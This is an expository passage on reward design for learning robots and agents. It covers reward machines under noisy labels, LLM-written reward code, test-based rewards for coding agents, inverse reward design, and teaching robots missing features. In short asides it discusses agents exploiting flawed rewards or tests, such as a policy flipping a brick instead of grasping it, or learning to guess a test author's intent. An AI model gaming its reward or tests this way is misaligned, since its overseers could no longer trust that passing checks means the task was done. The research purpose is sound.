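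In their main example, an agent moves around a grid and must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The automaton has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", as well as states that end the task. Suppose the agent has no coffee and steps onto the coffee machine's square:

1. The labelling function returns the event "coffee".
2. The automaton moves from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee".
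3. The reward for this step is 0, because the agent hasn't delivered the coffee.

If the agent then reaches the office, the reward is 1 and the task ends. If it had gone to the office first, the automaton would have stayed in "no coffee yet" and the reward would have been 0. The automaton's memory is finite, so it can't express rewards that depend on an unlimited count of past visits.

This automaton takes only a few lines to write because the labelling function detects the events. That is easy in the grid, where each event corresponds to a marked square. An automaton for the cup robot could be just as short, with the events "holding the cup", "over the laptop" and "at the table". But a real robot would have to recognise those events from camera images and joint sensors. Its labelling function would need something like the earlier laptop classifier, and reading the automaton would not show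 whether that classifier recognises a closed laptop.

### When the labels are wrong

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, argue that labelling functions in the real world are bound to be uncertain. A self-driving car, for example, has to use cameras and laser sensors, whose view may be obstructed, to judge whether a pedestrian is crossing.

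In the paper's example, a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and it assigns a 60% chance of gold to a square that actually contains pyrite. If the labelling function treats anything above 50% as true, the automaton moves to "has gold" as soon as the robot digs there, and the robot heads for the depot with pyrite.

A robot that keeps the probabilities can still go wrong if it treats each dig as independent evidence. Its belief that it has gold is 0.6 after one dig at the pyrite square, 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 after two, and about 0.99 after five. But digging again at the same square gives it no new information, because the same mistaken judgement produces the label each time. Li and colleagues prove that correlated errors like these can lead to dangerous behaviour. One of their remedies is a model that predicts the automaton's state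 directly from the whole history, without combining separate guesses about each event.

These methods reduce the damage from noisy labels, but they assume that the true rewards are available during training. Someone must therefore be able to label the training events correctly, even though the trained agent can act without such labels.

A wrong label can also leave no reward machine that fits the task. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes a five-step trip in which the agent gets coffee and reaches the office on the last step. The estimated labels wrongly place it at the office on the fourth step as well. The correct reward machine would then give the reward one step early, and the paper shows that no other reward machine using these labels can represent the reward function.

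More recent work learns the automaton from unreliable labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, search for a set of logical rules with the lowest score, where

score = length of the rules + penalties for the histories they fail to explain

The agent learns a new automaton whenever it produces a history that the current one seems unable to explain. The search gives more weight to histories with more certain labels, and it favors short descriptions, with length measured in terms of the given events. Across several levels of noise, the method performed about as well as methods given a hand-written automaton, and better than a neural network with memory but no automaton.

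Parac and colleagues' method still starts with a list of events and imperfect sensors for detecting them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the learner works from sequences of states without knowing the automaton or the labelling function. The labels are still functions of the recorded state, so an event can't depend on anything the state leaves out.

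### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, which shows the available variables, such as joint positions and object velocities. GPT-4 wrote several candidate reward functions over those variables, and the researchers trained an agent with each one. They then added a summary of the results to the prompt, including how each term in the reward had changed during training, so that GPT-4 could revise the best candidate.

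Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is good evidence that a language model can choose useful terms and weights when it has variables to work with and can test its choices. But Eureka ranked candidate rewards using a measure of success that people had written for each task. If that measure had counted a flipped brick as a grasped one, Eureka would have selected rewards that produced flipping.

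Like the true infection counts in the epidemic simulator, some of these variables, such as contact forces and the exact positions and velocities of objects, may be unavailable in the real world. Popov and colleagues used the exact positions of both bricks and noted that measuring them on a real robot might require extra equipment. One driving reward in Knox and colleagues' review calculates the car's desired speed from simulator information about traffic lights and obstacles that is available only during training.

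A robot doesn't always need the variables in its reward function after training. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) used a language model to help design the training of a robot dog that could balance on a yoga ball, then transferred the policy from simulation to a real robot. The policy can run on the robot's own sensors because the reward is needed only during training. But a cup robot that kept learning in its owner's kitchen would need a real way to detect spilled coffee, even though detecting it in a simulator might take one line of code.

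### Passing the tests

For an agent that writes software, the simplest reward is 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. "The tests pass" is a primitive that stands in for "the program does what the user asked". It takes little compute to check and gives the same result every time if the tests are deterministic.

Tests can accept a bad program because they check only some of its behaviour, as in the SpecBench results. They can also reject a good program, for example by requiring a function name that isn't in the instructions.

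An audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI released in February 2026 gives some idea of how common the second error can be. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because the audit concentrated on the tasks where such flaws were most likely to appear.

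The audit shows that careful screening can leave many faulty tests in place, but it doesn't measure how often the tests used in training are wrong, because SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark for comparing models rather than a training reward. The same fault would do more harm in training, where rejecting a correct program teaches the agent to avoid a good solution. An agent that often met such tests could learn to guess what the test's author had in mind instead of following the instructions.

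### The case for fixed primitives

Despite these problems, fixed primitives make a reward much easier to inspect. Knox and colleagues could compare the rewards for a crash and a parked car by doing arithmetic on published formulas, without training an agent or putting a car on the road. Popov and colleagues could trace the flipped brick to a single reference point. A reward model, or a set of written criteria that a language model applies, may have no single line to correct.

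Fixed primitives are also reusable. In the office grid, the same labelling function can support one automaton for delivering coffee and another for delivering mail. Once someone has tested the function that recognises the office, each new task can use it without testing it again. But any mistake in the function carries over to every task that uses it.

Hand-written features also let designers divide up the work of choosing weights. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, so a change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one room can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people design a separate reward for each environment and then combined the results.

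Their method treats each separate reward as evidence about a common set of true weights, w. If a designer chose weights vᵢ in environment i, the method assumes

P(vᵢ | w) ∝ exp(β·R(ξᵢ; w))

where ξᵢ is the best trajectory under vᵢ, R is that trajectory's return under w, and β measures how reliable the designer is. A possible w is therefore more likely if it gives high returns to the behaviour the designer produced in each room. Multiplying these probabilities across environments, along with a prior probability for w, gives a distribution over the true weights. The robot then plans using the average of that distribution.

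Suppose the cup robot works in two rooms, one with a laptop and the other with a sleeping cat. The owner could write a reward for the first room by deciding only how far the arm should stay from the laptop, and a reward for the second by deciding only how far it should stay from the cat. Each reward would reveal little about the weight for the object missing from that room, but together they would cover both weights.

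Ratner and colleagues tested the method on a grid navigation task with 30 participants, then on planning movements for a robot arm near a person and fragile objects. Across the two main studies, people using separate design took 51.4% less time on average. Their rewards led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward lost by not choosing the best behaviour. In further experiments that varied factors such as the difficulty and number of environments, separate design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret.

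Designing a separate reward for each environment had the greatest advantage when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, it performed about as well as designing a single reward. In the grid study, applying the same kind of inference to the single reward reduced its regret, but separate design still did significantly better, so part of the benefit came from dividing up the task.

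These experiments measured how well people could set weights on features they already had. In the grid study, participants saw the target behaviour and adjusted sliders until the robot reproduced it. The true reward used the same features as the sliders. If the cat had been missing from the list of features, dividing the task by room would not have added it, and the theorems on omitted attributes would still have applied.

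People without technical training can also work with explicit rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) asked people who weren't AI experts to specify objectives for given behaviours and to predict the behaviour that given objectives would produce. Some objectives were goals, which list conditions for the final state, and others were rewards, which assign numbers to features and actions. The researchers had expected participants to do better with goals, but they did about equally well with both. Participants strongly preferred goals, so people might be able to use a reward interface but not want to.

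Rani and colleagues count an objective as correct if the target behaviour is one of the best behaviours under it. By this definition, a reward of zero everywhere is correct for every behaviour, because all behaviours tie. They therefore distinguish underspecified objectives, which allow other behaviours to be equally good, from overspecified ones, which use more terms than necessary. The cup robot's original reward is underspecified in the lamp example because the two routes tie. A person can notice that tie and break it only if the interface offers a term for the laptop. In this study, the researchers supplied the terms in advance.

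## Can an agent tell that its features are inadequate?

An engineer who tests a robot only on tables without laptops has no reason to write a laptop penalty, even if she would want one. Her reward is good evidence of what she wants on those tables, but almost no evidence of what she wants near a laptop. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a method called inverse reward design on this observation. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interprets it given the environment the designer had in mind.

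The method relies on the model of the designer that Ratner and colleagues later applied to several environments at once. Let w* be the intended weights, w̃ the weights she wrote, and M̃ the world model of the training environment. The agent assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β·E[w*·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a trajectory the agent would follow in M̃ if it optimised w̃, φ(ξ) is the list of that trajectory's feature totals, and β is again the designer's reliability.

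Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights w are the intended ones. If φ̃ is the list of expected feature totals that w̃ produces in training,

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's belief before it sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, using each reward's own feature totals. Dividing by Z(w) stops weights from looking likely just because they give every trajectory a high return.

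Suppose one feature counts the steps the cup spends above a laptop, and the training table has no laptop. The total for that feature is 0 whatever the arm does, so its weight is multiplied by 0 in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The written reward therefore gives no information about the laptop weight. Even if the designer set that weight to 0, the agent remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

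Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in one of two ways. The first uses only a sample of those rewards. In the second, the agent works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then learns from that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

### Planning for the worst case

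Leaving a weight open makes the arm safer only if its planner accounts for the uncertainty. In the earlier example, the straight route returned −3.0 and the detour −3.2, and the straight route spent four steps above the laptop. Suppose the arm assigns equal probability to laptop weights of −1, 0 and 1. The straight route then returns −7.0, −3.0 or 1.0, while the detour returns −3.2 in every case. The straight route still has the better average, so an arm that maximises expected reward carries the coffee over the laptop, just as it would if it were certain the weight was 0. An arm that compares the worst cases takes the detour, because −3.2 is better than −7.0.

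Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst-case approach. Their agent samples sets of weights from its posterior and picks the trajectory that does best under the least favourable set. The agent was more robust when it chose the least favourable set separately at each step, instead of once for the whole trajectory. They suggest this is because a single sampled set then has to assign a low reward to only one type of terrain at a time.

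Worst-case planning depends awkwardly on where each feature's zero lies. The paper's example has two actions, a₁ and a₂, with feature lists φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both lists doesn't change the actions, but it makes a₂ score 0 under all weights. Action a₁ then scores below 0 under any weights that rank a₂ higher, so the agent chooses a₂ unless every sampled set of weights ranks a₁ higher. Subtracting φ₁ instead would make a₁ the default.

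The same change can make the cautious arm move over the laptop. If the laptop feature is the number of steps above the laptop, minus four, the straight route scores 0 on it and the detour scores −4. The straight route then returns −3.0 under all three weights, while the detour returns 0.8, −3.2 or −7.2, so the detour now has the lower worst-case return.

A risk-averse agent therefore needs a reference point to measure rewards against. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three and found that the average feature totals from training worked best. With this reference point, the agent falls back on behaviour it would have shown in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

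### Lavaland

The method was tested on grid maps called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The outcome measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the easier versions, the robot had a feature for each terrain. One of these versions had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could therefore head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot had no reason to favour either sensor, so it went to the target that both identified.

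The harder version had no lava feature. In each cell, the robot observed 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and had forgotten that lava might exist. The researchers turned these values into a proxy reward in two ways. First, they fitted a linear reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 labelled examples of the three familiar terrains. Second, they trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached the three values to its outputs.

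Inverse reward design kept the robot out of the lava about as well when the proxy was fitted to raw observations as it had in the easier versions. The robot had no feature named "lava", but the 50 numbers it observed still formed a different pattern for lava than for the safe terrains. Many sets of weights would lead to the same behaviour in training, and some of them penalise the lava pattern, so a worst-case planner avoids it.

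Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier has to label lava as dirt, grass or target, and a map with several lava cells has a good chance of containing at least one that it labels "target". The literal robot then heads for that cell because targets have the highest reward. Inverse reward design also had a harder inference problem. It had to find linear weights on the 50 numbers that roughly reproduced behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and to work out how uncertain those weights were. The labels are not a linear function of the numbers, so matching weights were much harder to find than when the proxy was itself linear in them.

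These experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show whether the model of the designer describes real engineers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the method can't be expected to work unless its set of possible rewards includes something close to the intended one. A robot that saw each terrain only as a red, green and blue value would probably not meet this condition. Suppose lava is pure red (1, 0, 0), grass is pure green (0, 1, 0) and the target is yellow (1, 1, 0). Any reward of the form w·φ must then give the target the sum of the rewards for lava and grass. If both of those are negative, the target's reward is negative too, whatever the weights, so caution about the weights can't fix this.

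Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. A giant pot of gold is as unfamiliar as lava, and some of the weights that fit the training behaviour penalise it. The researchers expected the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Asking about the open weights

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) describes how to choose those questions. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the assistant switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten overnight flights because the assistant never made a mistake that drew her attention to them, and it later buys a cheap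 overnight flight.

With ordinary inverse reward design, the assistant would remain uncertain about the overnight weight and couldn't tell whether Alice prefers overnight or daytime flights. In the active version, she is asked to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With one, the assistant would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. Her original reward gave no information about this choice because neither is the flight she wants most. She picks the reward that leads to the daytime flight, and the assistant infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

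The assistant selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | intended reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the assistant can't predict Alice's answer. Subtracting the second rules out questions that Alice herself would answer almost at random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights and on navigating a grid, with 20 features in each task and 100 new environments for evaluation. In one comparison, as few as five randomly chosen questions about small sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing informative questions instead improved the results further. Simulated designers answered the questions, and the simulation treated large sets of options as no harder to compare than small ones.

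An agent's certainty about the weights is no evidence that its features are adequate. In another experiment, the intended reward included products of features, like f·l in the cup example. The agent could learn this reward from questions about simple linear rewards when its set of possible rewards also included products. When it wrongly assumed that the intended reward was linear, its uncertainty still fell to a low level, but it behaved badly in new environments.

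An agent can't learn the weight of a feature by asking the designer about a training environment that lacks it. If the table has no laptop, two rewards that differ only in their laptop weight produce the same behaviour, so the designer has no basis for choosing between them. Mindermann and colleagues propose designing new environments to fill such gaps. If the laptop feature is already on the list, a program could find this gap by checking which features never changed during training, and the designer would then know to put a laptop on the table.

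### When no weights explain the correction

Inference over weights ranks the candidates against one another, so it always finds a best one, even if all of them are bad. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues added a check on whether any of the candidates explains what the person did. They assume that a person demonstrating a task chooses trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β·w·φ(ξ))

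Here β describes the person's consistency. With a high β, the person nearly always chooses a trajectory that is close to the best one under w, and with β = 0 the choice is random. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but this method infers it along with the weights. A demonstration that looks good under some weights makes those weights and a high β more likely. One that looks poor under all weights is best explained by a low β. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts the demonstration equally well, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's belief about the weights at all. The inferred β therefore acts as a measure of confidence. (The weight vectors must all have the same length, because doubling w and halving β would give identical predictions.)

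Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to a point just above a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Two of the four scenarios involved something the robot had no feature for.

| What people tried to do | Feature available? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
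| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The third scenario went wrong because some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot had an explanation that fitted those paths, so it detected no problem. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short route, and their demonstrations did lower the robot's confidence.

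In the table scenario, the robot had the right feature but the wrong model of how people move. The best path under its formula drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot interpreted as inconsistency. A low β can therefore mean either that a feature is missing or that the model of human behaviour is wrong, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

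A robot that receives corrections while it is moving needs a faster estimate. Bobu and colleagues' version asks how efficient the person's push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height. A person who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. Someone twisting the gripper to level the cup might also lower it slightly. A small downward push would have lowered it just as much, so the twist looks wasteful and β̂ is low.

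The robot then updates its weights by

new w = old w + α·q·(φ(corrected path) − φ(original path))

where α sets the size of the update and q is the estimated probability that the robot's features explain the correction. Earlier methods in effect set q to 1, so the twist would teach the robot something false about height. With q near 0, it teaches the robot almost nothing. To relate β̂ to q, the researchers had to collect corrections whose purpose they already knew.

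Twelve more people made single corrections. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to change (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Another study with 12 participants compared the new update with the earlier one, where q is always 1. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and in one task of each pair it lacked the relevant feature. The study measured regret, defined as the gap between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods performed about the same despite the new method's extra caution (p = 0.9991).

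Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't report that the robot completed the task better. This is expected, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing about height. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

This check also gets worse at detecting missing features as more features are added to express more goals. With one feature per state, some set of weights would make almost any demonstration look sensible, so a single demonstration would rarely lower the robot's confidence. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations, and more varied ones, until no single wrong explanation fits them all.

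### When a known feature varies too much

Low confidence indicates that something is wrong but not what it is. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) develops a more specific test for underspecified features, which are features the robot has but whose weights the demonstrations don't determine. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, but the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to keep track of everything at once.

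To represent this, the method gives each feature its own consistency, βᵢ:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(ξ))

If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its βᵢ is 0 and its weight could be anything. If the person truly doesn't care about the laptop, wᵢ is 0. The product is 0 either way, so the demonstrations can't distinguish neglect from indifference, and the robot has to ask:

1. It calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
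2. It compares that variance with simulated demonstrations in which the person either attended to the feature or ignored it.
3. It finds the set of features that the person most probably neglected, after a language model has removed irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple.
4. It names those features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, giving each feature a high βᵢ only in the set where the person was probably attending to it.

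In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations from simulated people who neglected one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. When they neglected one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features did, and this held for all four task features. When they neglected two, the size of the advantage varied by pair. The simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely. The researchers generated the reference demonstrations the same way, so the conditions favoured detection.

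The test fails on features that stay constant in training, where inverse reward design works well. Merker and colleagues list such features as one cause of underspecification, but the test treats their low variance as a sign of careful teaching. If the laptop sits in a far corner during every demonstration, the cup's distance from it may barely change, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

Twelve people also taught a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021, while the other conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. On this scale, 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories, so the gain was about 2% of that range.

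That gain came from the weighting in step 5 as much as from better demonstrations. Without the weighting, the demonstrations from the naming condition lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to assume what the person was attending to, which it would have to guess in the other conditions.

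Naming a feature also left the robot's request ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The spread of laptop distances rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with the explanation.

### Choosing between two paths

Repeating a demonstration is hard for someone who has already struggled to keep track of every feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot show the person two trajectories and ask which they prefer. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the underspecified ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so the most informative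 questions are about those features.

In simulation, this revision improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the unrevised beliefs. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and an explanation naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward significantly after ten questions (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, both p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, whereas an earlier group had rated that of guiding the arm at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

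The explanations can become a drawback if the robot keeps using them. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then declined. When people judge only the distance to the laptop, the robot can't learn from their answers how to trade that distance off against keeping the cup upright. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

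The robot can also wrongly flag a well-taught feature, in which case it throws away a good estimate and has to relearn it from the answers. In both user studies, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, so the results show that people can help once the robot asks about the right feature, but not how often the robot would find that feature from real people's demonstrations.

### A feature that isn't on the list

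Both 2026 methods start with a list of candidate features. If the list doesn't include the laptop, the robot can't calculate a variance for that feature or ask about it. Its questions can even make the learned reward less accurate. Suppose the arm has features only for path length and height, and it asks the owner to choose between the straight route and the detour. She picks the detour to protect her laptop. The only difference the arm can represent is that the detour is 0.2 metres longer, so it treats her answer as evidence that she likes long paths.

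One answer like this fits the arm's features. The problem shows up only when she prefers the short path on a table without a laptop, because no single weight on path length explains both answers. A confidence check like the one from 2020 could then detect that her choices look inconsistent, but it would not identify the laptop as the reason. Someone would still have to compare the two tables, work out which difference mattered, and give the arm a feature for it.

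Inverse reward design can handle something that has no named feature if the raw observations still distinguish it, as they did for lava. The arm might likewise avoid an unfamiliar object because the camera readings are unlike any in training. But if the arm's state records only the position of the cup, the state is the same whether or not there is a laptop on the table. The arm then has no uncertain weight to be cautious about.

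## Can people teach an agent the features it lacks?

When someone pushes the cup robot away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for the laptop, a confidence check can stop it from drawing the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. But to learn what the push meant, the robot needs a new feature that corresponds to something the person cares about.

In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues express this correspondence as a formula. They assume that a person judges a task through a representation φ_H, which contains only the aspects that matter to them, while the robot uses its own representation φ_R. The alignment between the two is

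ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over everything the person and the robot might observe, and F is a matrix of weights. The first term measures how closely weighted sums of the robot's features can reproduce the person's. The second is a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's representation, which discourages irrelevant features.

In the earlier four-state world, suppose the owner cares only about f·l, which is 1 when a full cup is over the laptop. The best weighted sum of 1, f and l is off by 0.25 in every state, so its total squared error is 0.25 and its alignment is −0.25 − 3λ. Using one feature per state reproduces f·l exactly but has an alignment of −4λ. Using f·l as the only feature has an alignment of −λ, the highest of the three.

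Nobody can observe φ_H directly, so the formula defines a target but not a method for reaching it. It also doesn't weight features by how much they matter to the reward, so an error in the laptop feature counts no more than an equal error in a feature the owner barely cares about.

The review also asks for representations that people can understand, which the formula doesn't measure. No common type of representation does well on every criterion:

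| Representation | Does it contain what the person cares about? | Size | How easy is it to recover? | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations (the "identity" representation) | Yes, if the sensors capture it | Very large | Hard | No |
| Hand-written features | Only if the designer thought of it | Small, but grows with each feature | Easy if the list is complete and short | Yes |
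| Embedding trained without human input | Depends on the training task | Small | Easy only if training separated out the right information | Sometimes, by the designer |
| Embedding trained with human input | More likely | Small | Easy if the input covered it | Sometimes, by the designer |

### Learning a reward from raw states

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. In the deep version, a neural network computes the reward directly from the raw state. Its inner layers can construct the features the reward depends on, so nobody has to list them.

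The version that Bobu and colleagues used as a baseline in 2022 relies on the familiar model of a noisy demonstrator, with β fixed at 1. Training repeatedly changes the network's parameters in the direction

average of ∇R(ξ) over demonstrations − average of ∇R(ξ) over sampled trajectories

where R(ξ) is a trajectory's total reward, ∇R(ξ) is its gradient with respect to those parameters, and the samples are trajectories that score well under the current reward. Each step raises the reward for what the person did and lowers it for what the robot would do. If the reward is linear, ∇R(ξ) is just the trajectory's list of feature totals, so training stops when the robot's average totals match the person's.

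A flexible network can fit a few demonstrations with many different reward functions. If the owner carries the cup around the laptop once, the network might learn to reward distance from the laptop, an upright cup or curved paths. All three fit the demonstration, but they lead to different behaviour when the laptop moves. The more numbers there are in the raw state, the more demonstrations it takes to rule out the wrong reward functions. Good demonstrations also avoid bad states, so they contain no examples of a cup above the keyboard.

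### Tracing a feature by hand

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, propose asking people to teach the missing feature separately from the reward. For the cup robot, the method works as follows:

1. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. The confidence check shows that the robot's features don't explain the push, so the robot stops.
2. The owner places the gripper above the laptop and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. This path is a feature trace. She gives several, in different directions and from different heights.
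3. The robot trains a small network, φ_new, to give higher values to states earlier in each trace.
4. It adds φ_new to its feature list with a weight of 0.
5. It returns to the original push, uses it to update the weight, and plans a new path.

A trace spares the owner from putting a number on each position, which people do unreliably. She only has to keep the feature decreasing as she moves. Step 3 uses the model

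P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ_new(s)) / (exp(φ_new(s)) + exp(φ_new(s′)))

and adjusts the network to make the observed orderings likely. Every pair of states in a trace provides one ordering, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, provides 465. Ten such traces provide 4,650.

These orderings don't determine how values in one trace compare with those in another, so a second term in the training loss pushes the network to give all the starting states the same value, and likewise all the end states. If the owner can't start where the feature is strongest, she can give a percentage for the starting point.

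As an example of step 5, suppose φ_new equals 1 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere, and the push moves the arm from the straight route to the detour. The total for φ_new falls from 4 to 0. With a step size of 0.1, its weight changes from 0 to −0.4. The straight route's return drops from −3.0 to −4.6, while the detour's stays at −3.2, so the arm now takes the detour. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so it doesn't also infer that the owner prefers long paths.

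Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, using traces from an expert to teach six features, including height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The learned version of the hardest feature, which penalised passing above or between two objects, had the right general shape but lacked the fine detail.

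The network had trouble when its input included both positions and orientations, because it learned accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. An owner teaching a new feature at home would need someone or some method to make that choice.

### Does teaching features separately help?

The 2022 paper compares this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning in three tasks, each with one missing feature. The deep network also received the features the robot already knew. It learned from up to ten demonstrations, averaging 61 states each, while feature teaching used up to ten of the shorter traces and a correction. Feature teaching produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), and its paths scored better under the true reward. The deep network's error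 did not fall consistently with more demonstrations.

In another experiment, the robot started with no features. Its teacher gave it ten traces for each feature and then one to three demonstrations to set the weights, while the deep network received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The deep network eventually did about as well when the table feature was the only one to learn, but it did worse with two or three features.

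In these experiments, the true reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the expert knew which ones to teach. The method was designed for this situation, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work for a goal that nobody had divided into features beforehand.

Twelve people new to the method then taught a simulated arm three features by dragging it with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, their features still led to better rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though the deep network had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Their features gave no reliable advantage when the robot had to build its whole reward from them. Errors in several features may add up, although the researchers partly blame the mouse interface, which they used because the pandemic ruled out an in-person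 study.

According to the 2024 review, rewards built from well-taught features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from the raw state.

### Comparing videos instead

Comparisons require less of a person than feature traces, which require identifying a feature and varying it deliberately. A person could watch the arm pass over the laptop at two different heights and then go around it, and say that the first two trips are more alike. An embedding consistent with this answer has to represent the laptop in some way.

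*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites *SIRL* (2023), short for "Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning", as an example of learning from similarity questions. According to the paper, earlier work on aligning representations with users relied on predefined features or simple states such as positions. The paper's method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses camera images and people's preference rankings of videos.

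The method starts with a vision network already trained on ordinary photographs, and adjusts its last layer to output 32 numbers per image. When a person ranks three videos i, j and k from best to worst, the method treats j as more similar to i than k is:

P(ranking) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

To calculate the distance d between two videos, the method uses optimal transport, which matches their frames so that the total distance between the matched frames' embeddings is as small as possible. Training on many rankings moves the good videos closer together and the bad ones further away. The robot's own camera frames are then matched in the same way to those of a demonstration the person likes, and a smaller total distance gives a higher reward.

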